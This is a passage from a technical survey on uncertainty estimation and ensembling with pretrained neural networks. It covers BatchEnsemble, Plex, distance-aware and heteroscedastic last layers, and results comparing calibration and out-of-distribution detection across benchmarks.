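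On heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the singular value ensemble was better calibrated than the ordinary ensemble. It also did better with stronger pretraining. With random weights instead of pretrained ones, it was the worst method tested, which is expected because the fixed directions then contain no useful knowledge.

The members of the singular value ensemble disagreed very little. On CIFAR-100 images, their average disagreement, measured by the entropy difference, was 0.007, compared with 0.110 for an ordinary ensemble. On unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 0.026 and 0.354. The small absolute size of the disagreement did not matter for detection, because disagreement separated the two datasets about equally well in both ensembles, with an AUROC of 82.7% for the singular value ensemble and 82.5% for the ordinary one.

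Turkoglu and colleagues also increased disagreement by starting the members further apart. On the flower images, randomly changing the singular values by about 1% gave 94.8% accuracy. Changing them by about 10% nearly tripled the disagreement but cut accuracy to 76.3%. As Abe and colleagues had found for networks trained from scratch, extra disagreement is harmful when it makes the members worse.

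### Sharing everything but the last layer

The designs above all run the network once for each member. A last-layer ensemble runs it once for all members, because it freezes one network and trains several final layers, or heads, on its features. However, the heads tend to learn the same function. When the features are fixed and each head is linear, the training loss has no separate local minima for the heads to reach, so different starting weights make little lasting difference.

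Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, first tried forcing the heads' weights to point in different directions, but this barely affected the heads' predictions. They then gave each head a small internal layer and penalized correlations between the heads' internal values. With ten heads on a small image network, the average variance between predictions rose from 0.00005 to 0.0093, compared with 0.0221 for ten separate networks. Expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary test images fell from 0.135 to 0.090, compared with 0.035 for the separate networks.

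More disagreement did not always help the heads detect unfamiliar images. On this small network, AUROC for classes absent from training fell from 64.4% to 59.1%. On a stronger 18-layer network, it rose from 84.3% to 85.8% for images similar to the training data and from 89.2% to 91.2% for very different ones. But the original network's largest softmax probability, without an ensemble, scored 85.9% and 90.9% on these two groups, and a method that measures the distance to the nearest training images scored 88.7% and 93.4%.

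These image networks were trained on CIFAR-10 rather than on broad data. When the researchers put the heads on a frozen pretrained language model, the new penalty no longer gave an advantage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA-13b, the problem was more basic because final layers alone could not learn the tasks well. On commonsense questions, a last-layer ensemble was 52% accurate, compared with 83% for the LoRA ensemble.

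### What has to differ between members

The most direct comparison comes from Mustafa and colleagues, who built several kinds of ensemble from 50-layer networks pretrained on the same collection of 300 million images or on parts of it. These are average accuracies on the 19 tasks:

| What differs between members | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed in fine-tuning | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate | 75.6% |
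| Random seed in pretraining | 76.5% |
| Part of the data used for pretraining | 76.4% |
| Pretraining, plus how fine-tuning alters the images | 77.6% |

Ensembles whose members' pretraining differed only in its random seed beat both kinds of ensemble built from one checkpoint. Their members also varied somewhat in learning rate, so the fair comparison is with the second row, which they beat by about one point. Differences in size mattered less. Combining networks of three sizes raised the accuracy of ensembles with differently pretrained members from 76.4% to 76.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

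Varying only the fine-tuning seed is the least reliable way to gain from ensembling. In Mühlematter and colleagues' results, averaging sixteen fully fine-tuned models added 3.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 but did not improve detection of house-number images as unfamiliar. With LoRA, the same kind of ensemble improved both accuracy and detection, so the fine-tuning method can partly make up for a shared checkpoint. Combining models with different pretraining is safer when suitable ones are available to download.

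Mustafa and colleagues also compared their ensembles with a single pretrained network that had 40 times as many parameters as one ensemble member. The large network averaged 76.2%, slightly below the 76.8% of an ensemble with varied pretraining, and the ensembles could match it with less than a sixth of the compute. The large network did better on ordinary photographs (86.0% against 82.6%), but the ensemble did better on tasks that involve more than recognizing one object (67.2% against 62.2%). Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers selected its members from 60 fine-tuned candidates.

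## What did Plex gain by adding uncertainty methods to large pretrained models?

In 2022, Tran and colleagues tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one large pretrained model. Their Plex models (short for "pretrained large model extensions") add a lightweight form of ensembling and a last layer that represents uncertainty explicitly to standard transformers. The researchers also tested the same transformers without these additions to separate the effect of the uncertainty methods from the effects of size and pretraining.

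The image models are vision transformers with 22 million parameters (Small), 87 million (Base) and 325 million (Large). Their pretraining data were either ImageNet-21k or JFT, a web collection of up to 4 billion images. The language models extend T5, which turns one text into another, and have 77, 250 and 880 million parameters. Ten types of task measure what the researchers call reliability:

| Task | What it tests |
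|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Selective prediction | Whether the least confident answers are the wrong ones |
| Open-set recognition | Whether confidence falls on classes absent from training |
| Label uncertainty | Whether probabilities match the spread of people's answers |
| In-distribution generalization | Predictions on ordinary test data |
| Covariate shift | Predictions on changed inputs, such as artistic renditions |
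| Subpopulation shift | Predictions on groups that are rare or absent in training |
| Active learning | Choosing which examples to have labelled |
| Few-shot learning | Learning from 1 to 25 examples per class |
| Few-shot uncertainty | Calibration and open-set recognition after few-shot learning |

The tasks use 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for testing under shift. The overall score is an average of 139 metrics for images and 54 for language, each rescaled from 0 to 100. The average gives every metric the same weight, so it can hide large differences between tasks.

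### BatchEnsemble

The lightweight ensemble in Plex is BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, designed to avoid storing a full network for each member. All members share one weight matrix W₀ in each layer. Member i also has two short vectors, rᵢ with one number per input and sᵢ with one number per output, and its weights are

Wᵢ = W₀ ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose the shared weight from the third input to the fifth output is 2. If a member's r has 1.1 as its third entry and its s has 0.9 as its fifth, that member uses a weight of 2 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 1.98. Another member with 0.8 and 1.2 in those places uses 1.92. A member can therefore scale each input and output of the layer, but it can't change one weight independently of the rest.

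For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, four BatchEnsemble members need 8,192 extra numbers (2,048 each), less than 1% of the 1.05 million shared weights. One processor can also run all the members' calculations in a single batch. Wen and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble with four members made predictions three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, a single network was 78.3% accurate, BatchEnsemble 80.3% and an ordinary ensemble 81.0%. BatchEnsemble trained for 50% more passes through the data than the single network, because each member saw only part of every batch.

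Plex uses BatchEnsemble only in the last two blocks of the transformer. The ensemble members have identical weights before those blocks, so they can share most of the computation.

### A last layer that measures distance

An ordinary last layer can give very confident answers to inputs that are nothing like the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, asked what a model should predict for such inputs if it has to prepare for the worst. For several common scoring rules, including NLL and the Brier score, their answer is

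prediction = q × (the model's usual probabilities) + (1 − q) × (equal probabilities)

where q is the probability that the input comes from the training domain. If a network gives beagle 0.9 among three breeds and q is 0.7, the best prediction for beagle is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.73. This is a cautious rule, because it assumes that the true label of an unfamiliar input could be as far as possible from the model's guess. A pickup truck shown to a model that knows only ordinary trucks is a milder case.

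To follow the rule, a model has to detect how far an input is from its training data. Liu and colleagues replaced the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It starts from the network's internal features h(x) and calculates

φ(x) = cos(A h(x) + b)
logit = φ(x)ᵀβ
variance = φ(x)ᵀ (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x)

A and b are random numbers that stay fixed, β contains the trained weights, and ΦᵀΦ is the sum of φφᵀ over the training examples. In a simplified case, φ has two entries and all 99 training examples have φ = (1, 0). The matrix I + ΦᵀΦ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new input with φ = (1, 0) has a variance of 1/100, while one with φ = (0, 1) has a variance of 1. The model computes the variance and adjusts its predicted probabilities in one pass through the network. The higher variance pulls the probabilities closer together, so the model is less confident about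 the unfamiliar input.

The layer can't help if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. Liu and colleagues therefore added spectral normalization, which limits the size of the hidden weight matrices to help preserve distances between inputs. Tran and colleagues found that pretrained features already preserved meaningful distances, so pretraining made this part of the method unnecessary and they left it out.

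### A last layer for ambiguous labels

The Gaussian process layer is for unfamiliar inputs, but some familiar inputs are hard to label. *ImageNet* includes about 100 dog breeds, and *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that human labellers often struggle to tell them apart. This makes label errors more common for some images than for others, a pattern statisticians call heteroscedastic noise.

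The heteroscedastic last layer comes from Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*. Instead of producing one set of logits, it produces a normal distribution over logits and averages the resulting probabilities:

u ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))
probabilities = average of softmax(u) over u

The full method also divides u by a temperature. Suppose the beagle logit is on average 2 higher than the terrier logit. Without noise, beagle gets a probability of 0.88. If noise makes the difference 4 half the time and 0 the other half, beagle gets (0.98 + 0.50)/2 = 0.74. The covariance matrix Σ(x) depends on the image, so a clear photograph can have little noise and an ambiguous one a lot. It also allows noise to be correlated across classes, and Collier and colleagues found that it captured confusion between similar classes and between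 objects that often appear together. With 1,000 classes, Σ has a million entries, so the method uses a low-rank approximation. The method raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, to 79.3%.

Tran and colleagues tested this layer on images that many people had labelled, comparing the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. The layer improved the match on both datasets. Full Plex did best on the ImageNet version, apart from an ordinary ensemble that used more compute, but it did worse on the CIFAR-10 version.

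### What has to be in place during pretraining

On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble did better on all three metrics when it was used in both pretraining and fine-tuning than when it was added only for fine-tuning. When it is added late, the shared weights are already pretrained, but the member vectors start from random values. Both last layers worked about as well when added only for fine-tuning. This makes them much easier to use, because a team can add them to a downloaded model.

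Ordinary ensembles also depend on what happens during pretraining. The table shows average scores on the image tasks, out of 100:

| | Prediction | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 91.13 | 92.71 |
| Four models fine-tuned from one checkpoint | 91.41 | 92.83 |
| Four models pretrained separately | 91.99 | 93.44 |

Separate pretraining gave about three times the gain in prediction and six times the gain in uncertainty estimation. This agrees with Mustafa and colleagues' results on accuracy and extends them to uncertainty.

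"Plex" refers to the best image model and the best language model. The image model used BatchEnsemble in both pretraining and fine-tuning, with a heteroscedastic layer added in fine-tuning. The language model combined BatchEnsemble with a Gaussian process layer. The researchers lacked the compute to repeat pretraining for language, so they added every method to the official T5 checkpoints during fine-tuning. The language results therefore test BatchEnsemble only in fine-tuning, which worked less well for images than using it in both stages.

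### Size and pretraining data

Larger models had higher overall scores for both images and language, and more pretraining data also helped. In one test, pretrained models received ten labelled examples of each ImageNet class. Their accuracy levelled off at 73.0% with 300 million pretraining images but reached 74.6% with 4 billion.

A model's training loss on JFT predicted most of its scores. In absolute value, since a lower loss goes with a higher score, the correlation was 0.977 with the overall score, 0.973 with robustness and 0.982 with adaptation to new data, but only 0.762 with uncertainty. Squaring these figures shows that pretraining loss accounts for about 95% of the variation in the overall score, but only 58% of the variation in uncertainty. Calibration was the main exception, while detection of unfamiliar classes had a correlation of 0.99 with predictive performance. Better pretraining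 should therefore improve predictions and detection, but it is less reliable for improving calibration.

Pretraining also made the models' uncertainty more useful for active learning. Without pretraining, labeling the images the model was least sure about worked no better than labeling random ones. With pretraining on JFT, this method matched the best accuracy of random labeling with 10% to 38% fewer labels on four datasets. These tests compared Plex with and without pretraining, so they don't show whether the added uncertainty methods helped.

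The researchers also compared larger models with ordinary ensembles of smaller ones. Each step up in size took about four times as much compute, roughly the same as running four copies of the smaller model. Adding members always helped, but the larger single model tended to beat the ensemble of four. Mustafa and colleagues had found the opposite for ensembles with varied pretraining, but Tran and colleagues ensembled models of one kind, so the two results are compatible. (Later work on language models varies the budget more systematically.)

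This result favours larger models over ordinary ensembles, but it doesn't count against Plex's additions, which need so little compute that a team can add them to the larger model too. Plex should therefore be judged by how much its additions improve a model that is already large.

### Small gains on images

Plex roughly halved the average ECE on ordinary test images, but this was already below 0.025. It also reduced ECE under shift. For unfamiliar classes, the gains were mostly tiny. This table gives the AUROC when the largest softmax probability is the score. The models on the first four rows are all Large, and all six used JFT for pretraining:

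| Model | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | ImageNet vs places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 99.6% | 93.2% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 82.8% |
| Heteroscedastic layer in fine-tuning | 99.6% | 92.5% | 98.4% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 99.6% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 83.4% |
| Plex | 99.7% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 83.1% |
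| Plex, Base | 99.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 90.6% | 80.1% |
| Plex, Small | 99.0% | 88.2% | 95.7% | 86.4% | 77.3% |

On four of the five tests, Plex improved on the plain Large model by 0.6 points or less. On the fifth, which measured how well a CIFAR-100 model recognized CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, it gained 2.5 points. The heteroscedastic layer alone gained 1.9 points, so BatchEnsemble may have contributed little. Going from Small to Large Plex improved the same test by 9.0 points.

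For detecting unfamiliar images, changing the score helped more than switching to Plex. Scoring images by the largest logit instead of the largest probability raised the plain model's AUROC for photographs of places from 82.8% to 88.0%, while Plex reached at most 85.7% with any of the three simple scores tested. On the CIFAR test where Plex gained most, using the Mahalanobis distance as the score gave 98.2% for the plain model and 98.4% for Plex. Tran and colleagues wanted a model that works well without a special score for each task, and by that standard Plex is an improvement. But someone who only needs to detect unfamiliar images can get most of the benefit, or more, by changing the score used with a plain pretrained model.

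The additions had mixed effects on other tasks. When the models learned from a few examples, BatchEnsemble improved accuracy by 1 to 2 points, but calibration was about the same for every method. On video frames that differ slightly from one another, Plex and the plain model were about equally stable. On rare subgroups of CIFAR images, BatchEnsemble and the last layer helped, but pretraining seems to have helped more.

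### Larger gains in some language tasks

For language, Tran and colleagues concluded that the choice of method affected uncertainty more than model size did. Plex Base, with 250 million parameters, was on average better calibrated than the plain Large model, with 880 million. This average leaves out the toxic-comment task because about 90% of its comments are harmless, which makes a low ECE too easy to get.

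The conclusion is less certain for selective prediction. The detailed results include eight combinations of task and test data, and the plain Large model scored higher than Plex Base on five of them, including all three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Plex Base scored higher on both tests that used requests to a chatbot.

Comparing models of the same size shows where the additions helped:

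| Test | Plain Base | Plex Base | Plain Large | Plex Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence entailment, ordinary text | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| Sentence entailment, misleading word overlap | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.817 | 0.803 |
| Chatbot requests, rare types | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.843 | 0.871 |
| Chatbot requests, detecting unsupported ones | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.692 | 0.781 |
| Toxic comments, new websites | 0.820 | 0.816 | 0.823 | 0.816 |

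Higher scores are better throughout. The fourth row averages the AUROC and a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, for requests similar to ones the chatbot can handle. Size alone didn't help here, since the plain Large model did slightly worse than the plain Base model, but Plex Large did much better than either. On sentences with misleading word overlap, such as "the doctor saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the doctor", Plex helped the Base model, but the Large model did better without it.

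Plex was not always the best method tested. Monte Carlo dropout did best on toxic comments, with 0.837 for the Large model on new websites. Small Plex was often worse than the plain Small model. For detecting similar but unsupported requests with Base models, BatchEnsemble alone had an AUROC of 90.9%, and adding the Gaussian process layer to make Plex lowered it to 89.0%. An ordinary ensemble reached only 88.4%, perhaps because all its members started from the same T5 checkpoint. Giving each member a Gaussian process layer raised this to 91.6%, but that ensemble used about ten times as much memory and compute as one model.

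### Retina scans

Photographs of the retina can show diabetic eye disease, and they look very unlike web images. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned models on scans from the United States and tested them on more American scans and on scans from India, which came from different equipment and patients. They compared the results with earlier 50-layer convolutional networks trained from scratch, including the best ensemble of them. The pretrained models in this table are both Large and used JFT:

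| | Ensemble from scratch | Pretrained, no additions | Plex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, United States | 91.6% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| NLL, United States | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy, India | 87.6% | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| NLL, India | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

On American scans, even a single network trained from scratch was more accurate than Plex, at 90.9%. Tran and colleagues suggest that retina scans may be too different from the pretraining images for pretraining to be useful. But this can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining helped on the Indian scans. The plain pretrained model made more mistakes there than the ensemble, but its NLL was 0.49 compared with the ensemble's 0.92, evidently because it was much less confident when it was wrong. The networks also had different designs, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

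The Indian scans are also one of the clearest cases in which the additions changed the result, raising the pretrained model's accuracy from below the ensemble's to above it. The same happened when the model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with accuracy rising from 87.2% to 88.4%.

Most of this benefit may come from the heteroscedastic layer. In a related test, the researchers let models reject the scans they were least sure about and averaged accuracy over all rejection rates. They used ordinary and shifted scans for each of two shifts, a change of country and more severe disease than in training. The heteroscedastic layer alone matched or beat full Plex on all four tests, while the Gaussian process layer alone did worse than adding nothing.

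After the change of country, rejecting uncertain scans did not always improve accuracy on the rest. Past a certain point, rejecting more scans lowered it, so some of each model's mistakes were among its most confident answers. A clinic that sent only the least certain scans to a doctor would miss those mistakes.

### Is BatchEnsemble really an ensemble?

BatchEnsemble was the best of the tested additions for pretraining, and Tran and colleagues describe it as capturing epistemic uncertainty. Newer evidence raises doubts about that description. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compares four-member versions of several methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer convolutional network. Disagreement here is the entropy difference, and the corrupted images have the heaviest corruption:

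| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | NLL, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 2.545 | none |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 2.357 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 2.054 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 1.682 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was about as accurate and as well calibrated as one network, and its members' predictions hardly differed. It was no better than one network at detecting that images of house numbers were unlike its training data, with an AUROC of 88.8% compared with 89.3%. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the members' weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction and their predictions were nearly identical. The method also saved little training time in this study. When every member trained on every image, training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep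 ensemble and 15 for a single network.

The paper attributes this to the members having too little freedom to differ. Two members' weights can differ only by scaling rows and columns, so the members can't learn most of the weight combinations that a deep ensemble could. However, Wen and colleagues used wider networks and trained them for several times as long. They also argued that members differ more when a network has many parameters relative to its training data, and the 2026 study didn't test that claim.

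A second 2026 study, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues), reached the opposite conclusion for other kinds of data, namely tables (such as census records) and time series (such as daily temperatures). BatchEnsemble generally matched deep ensembles on these data, including under shift. On unusual Californian house-price data, both had about a third of the error of a single network (0.18 against 0.54), although the variance between members was only 0.073 for BatchEnsemble, compared with 0.386 for the deep ensemble.

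Blørstad and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks make it hard for the members to differ because these networks reuse the same weights across an image. They concede that this doesn't explain the result on handwritten digits, which came from a network without convolutions. Size may be part of the explanation, since their networks were so small that ten members' vectors added a lot of capacity. On the census data, BatchEnsemble had 7,584 parameters, compared with 4,610 for the dropout network. In the CIFAR-10 study, the vectors increased the number of parameters by less than half a percent.

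Neither study tested a large pretrained transformer, so neither shows directly what BatchEnsemble does in Plex. But Blørstad and colleagues also tested BatchEnsemble in only some of a network's layers, and Plex uses it only in its last two blocks. In a ten-layer network trained on an artificial problem, using BatchEnsemble in fewer than eight layers gave significantly worse predictions than using it in all ten. Ensemble members that share all but the last two blocks of a 24-block transformer may be even less able to differ from one another.

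If Plex's members are nearly identical, its gains must come mostly from something other than averaging different predictions. Training with several slightly different scalings of the same weights may produce better features. This would fit with BatchEnsemble working best when it is present during pretraining, and with it improving few-shot accuracy but not few-shot calibration. This explanation can't account for everything, because BatchEnsemble improved the language models' detection of unsupported requests even though it was added only for fine-tuning.

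Turkoglu and colleagues' singular value ensembles showed that low disagreement among members doesn't prove that averaging is useless, either. Tran and colleagues report Plex's scores but not how much its members disagree. A direct test would be to run a trained Plex model with only one of its members. If that member did as well as the full model, Plex would be evidence for better training of single models, not for ensembling.

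## Which methods lead when pretrained models are tested on many uncertainty tasks?

Plex's overall score is an average over many tasks, but a team choosing a method usually has one task in mind. It needs to know whether the same methods lead when the task, the data and the network change. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared Bayesian methods and ensembles on six WILDS datasets. These have shifts from real applications, unlike the artificial corruptions in most of the 2019 comparison:

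| Dataset | Task | Network | What changes at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area, from satellite images | ResNet-18 | Countries |
| iWildCam | 182 species in wildlife camera pictures | ResNet-50 | Camera locations |
| FMoW | 62 kinds of building and land use | DenseNet-121 | Years |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 genetic treatments, from images of cells | ResNet-50 | Experimental batches |
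| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | DistilBERT | Demographic groups mentioned |
| Amazon | Star rating of a product review | DistilBERT | Reviewers |

All the image networks started from ImageNet weights except the PovertyMap network, which started from random weights. DistilBERT is a pretrained language model. All of these models are small by today's standards.

### Ensembles led on images but not on text

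The baseline was one network with ordinary training. Seligmann and colleagues compared it with deep ensembles of four or five members, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace approximations and several kinds of variational inference. In the fine-tuned models, they applied one of these, Bayes by Backprop, only to the last layer. Another method, SWAG, records the weights at intervals late in training and fits a bell-shaped distribution to them. The researchers also built ensembles from most of the Bayesian methods. These are some of the results on shifted data, with CivilComments scored on the group where each method was least accurate:

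| Method | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam NLL | CivilComments accuracy | CivilComments NLL | Amazon accuracy | Amazon NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 1.514 | 42.0% | 1.455 | 65.5% | 0.815 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | 1.068 | 41.9% | 1.416 | 65.9% | 0.800 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | 1.317 | 44.8% | 0.872 | 63.9% | 0.840 |
| Ensemble of SWAG | 76.2% | 1.009 | 42.9% | 0.819 | 64.6% | 0.828 |
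| Bayes by Backprop | 71.8% | 1.543 | 53.7% | 2.192 | 69.5% | 0.898 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 74.8% | 1.164 | 52.5% | 1.801 | 70.9% | 0.748 |

On images, ensembling made every method more accurate under shift. The deep ensemble also cut ECE from 0.140 to 0.019 on iWildCam, and from 0.526 to 0.271 in the region where FMoW models did worst.

On text, the deep ensemble barely differed from a single network, while Bayes by Backprop was much more accurate than either. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles don't help when fine-tuning large transformers, but in their own results an ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models had the best accuracy and NLL of any method on shifted Amazon reviews.

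Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all members start from the same pretrained weights and end in the same region, but the members of the image ensembles also shared a checkpoint. The learning rate may matter more. The text models trained for three to five epochs, while the fine-tuned image models trained for 12 to 90 epochs at learning rates three to ten times as high, so the text models probably stayed closer to their starting point. Seligmann and colleagues doubt that differences in training are the cause, since iWildCam and CivilComments needed similar numbers of weight updates, but each update is smaller at a lower learning rate. They also warn that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT. Wang and colleagues' later LoRA ensembles of a much larger language model did improve accuracy and calibration.

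Bayes by Backprop's lead on text seems to come from better classification rather than better handling of shift. It was 5.2 points more accurate than the ordinary network on Amazon reviews by familiar reviewers, and 4.0 points more accurate on reviews by new ones. It was also less well calibrated on the new reviewers, with an ECE of 0.154 against the ordinary network's 0.067. On the worst group of comments, every method had a higher (worse) NLL than 0.693, the score from giving every comment a 50% chance of being toxic.

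The most faithful Bayesian approximations did not lead either. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of variational networks came closest to the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but the variational ensemble was 65.7% accurate, compared with 73.3% for a deep ensemble.

### Changing the task changes the leader

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a wider comparison, with 19 methods and 13 tasks. On ImageNet, they added each method to the same pretrained ResNet-50. When the task was to give wrong answers a higher uncertainty than right ones, most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's. Temperature scaling and a Laplace approximation were no better than the ordinary network at this but had much lower ECE. The Mahalanobis distance was the best detector of corrupted images but couldn't tell right answers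 from wrong ones on clean images.

Rankings also depended on the dataset. For nine of the 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet. As corruption increased on ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25%, but the uncertainty scores separated right from wrong answers almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the scores got worse as accuracy fell. Results from small image datasets are therefore a poor guide to how methods behave at larger scale.

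The same benchmark tested whether methods can distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, and the entropy formula splits the uncertainty in that distribution into aleatoric (from ambiguity) and epistemic (from unfamiliarity) parts. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method, including deep ensembles. If an animal shelter sorted its photographs by either part, the order would be much the same, so the split would do little to separate blurred pictures from rare breeds.

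Part of this correlation comes from how logits convert to probabilities. Suppose two members answer a yes-or-no question and their logits differ by 1. Their probabilities might be 0.38 and 0.62 if they are unsure, but 0.984 and 0.994 if they are confident. The same difference in logits therefore produces more disagreement when members are unsure, which fits Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement tends to rise with the members' own uncertainty.

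Some correlation is also unavoidable, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and models learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing the ordinary network's entropy with the Mahalanobis distance, which is promising, but low correlation isn't enough by itself, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with entropy. Their models had also trained on plenty of data, and the two kinds of uncertainty might separate better when data are scarce.

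### The choice of pretrained model

Those comparisons mostly hold the network fixed. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) instead compares 523 existing ImageNet classifiers on ordinary test images, and finds large differences. One vision transformer could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, while EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 95% accuracy no matter how many images it declined to classify.

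A well-chosen plain model could also beat one designed for uncertainty. The Large version of Plex had an AUROC of 87.7% for ranking right answers above wrong ones, while a plain vision transformer with fewer parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, reached 88.5%. Eighteen transformers pretrained on that dataset beat Plex, including two with no more than 36 million parameters. Monte Carlo dropout made models worse at this ranking.

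More pretraining data doesn't explain the results, because some transformers without pretraining also ranked their answers very well. In matched comparisons, distillation (training one network to imitate another's predictions) improved both AUROC and ECE more than pretraining on ImageNet-21k did. Galil and colleagues could not identify what the best transformers had in common. They tested no shifted images here, so their results don't show which models would keep their advantage under shift.

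### Uncertainty on an unseen dataset

Pretrained features are useful on new datasets with little or no further training, and ideally a model's uncertainty would transfer in the same way. *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023) tests this by training eleven methods on ImageNet and applying them, without fine-tuning, to pictures of birds, cars and products. The networks have no outputs for the new classes, so the test uses their internal features to find the most similar other picture and checks whether the two belong to the same class. A good uncertainty score is high when they don't.

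The best method had an AUROC of 0.57 on this test, slightly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. An ordinary network trained on the new classes reached 0.68. Most models scored above 0.7 on ImageNet itself, but a model's score there barely predicted its score on the new data (rank correlation 0.09). A better predictor was whether the model became less certain when part of an image was cropped away, with a correlation of 0.54.

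One of the two leading methods adds an output that learns to predict the network's loss on each image. Kirchhof and colleagues report that ensembles failed to transfer, but they tested only last-layer ensembles, so this isn't evidence about full deep ensembles. ImageNet is also a narrow source of pretraining data by current standards.

### What newer suites have found

Results still differed by task in 2026. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but deep ensembles were clearly better at detecting textures and wildlife photographs unlike the training images. Evidential methods, which train a network to output an amount of evidence for each class, were among the worst at both tasks. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which tested vision transformers, an ensemble of three had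 the best accuracy, 82.19%.

In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) tested a harder task, labeling every pixel in an image. They fine-tuned SAM2, a large pretrained segmentation model, on street scenes and tested it with synthetic rain and fog. Their sub-ensemble has ten separate decoders that share SAM2's image encoder. Test-time augmentation averages predictions for flipped and rescaled copies of an image.

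In the table, "overlap" is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. "Errors flagged" is the share of wrong pixels whose uncertainty is above the image's median, so random scores would flag about 50%.

| Method | Overlap, rain | ECE, rain | Errors flagged, rain | Overlap, fog | ECE, fog | Errors flagged, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
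| No additions | 46.7% | 0.051 | 80.9% | 54.0% | 0.031 | 80.1% |
| Test-time augmentation | 49.0% | 0.008 | 83.9% | 56.5% | 0.075 | 77.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.4% | 0.053 | 78.3% | 54.5% | 0.057 | 81.4% |
| Sub-ensemble | 45.7% | 0.071 | 83.2% | 51.1% | 0.048 | 89.5% |
| Evidential | 40.9% | 0.122 | 75.1% | 51.0% | 0.143 | 67.1% |

Test-time augmentation had the best calibration in rain but the second worst in fog, where the plain model was best. The sub-ensemble found the most errors in fog but segmented less accurately than the plain model in both conditions.

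Heavier shift can also reverse a method's effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles of final layers on one frozen satellite model lowered ECE by 0.009 under light cloud and 0.026 under moderate cloud, but raised it by 0.027 under heavy cloud. Across the models tested, a Gaussian process layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud while keeping accuracy similar.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that the usual tests leave little room for fine-tuning to improve language models. On a set of science questions, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. A Bayesian method tested there mostly recalibrates a model that was already accurate, and on a similar dataset temperature scaling was often competitive. They therefore added tasks with more to learn, such as working out the output of a logic circuit, where fine-tuning raised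 accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%.

Fine-tuning can also create the overconfidence that these methods are meant to correct. On two-choice commonsense questions, it raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but worsened NLL from 1.656 to 2.614. With larger training sets for this task, the differences between methods mostly disappeared.

### Why the rankings are hard to compare

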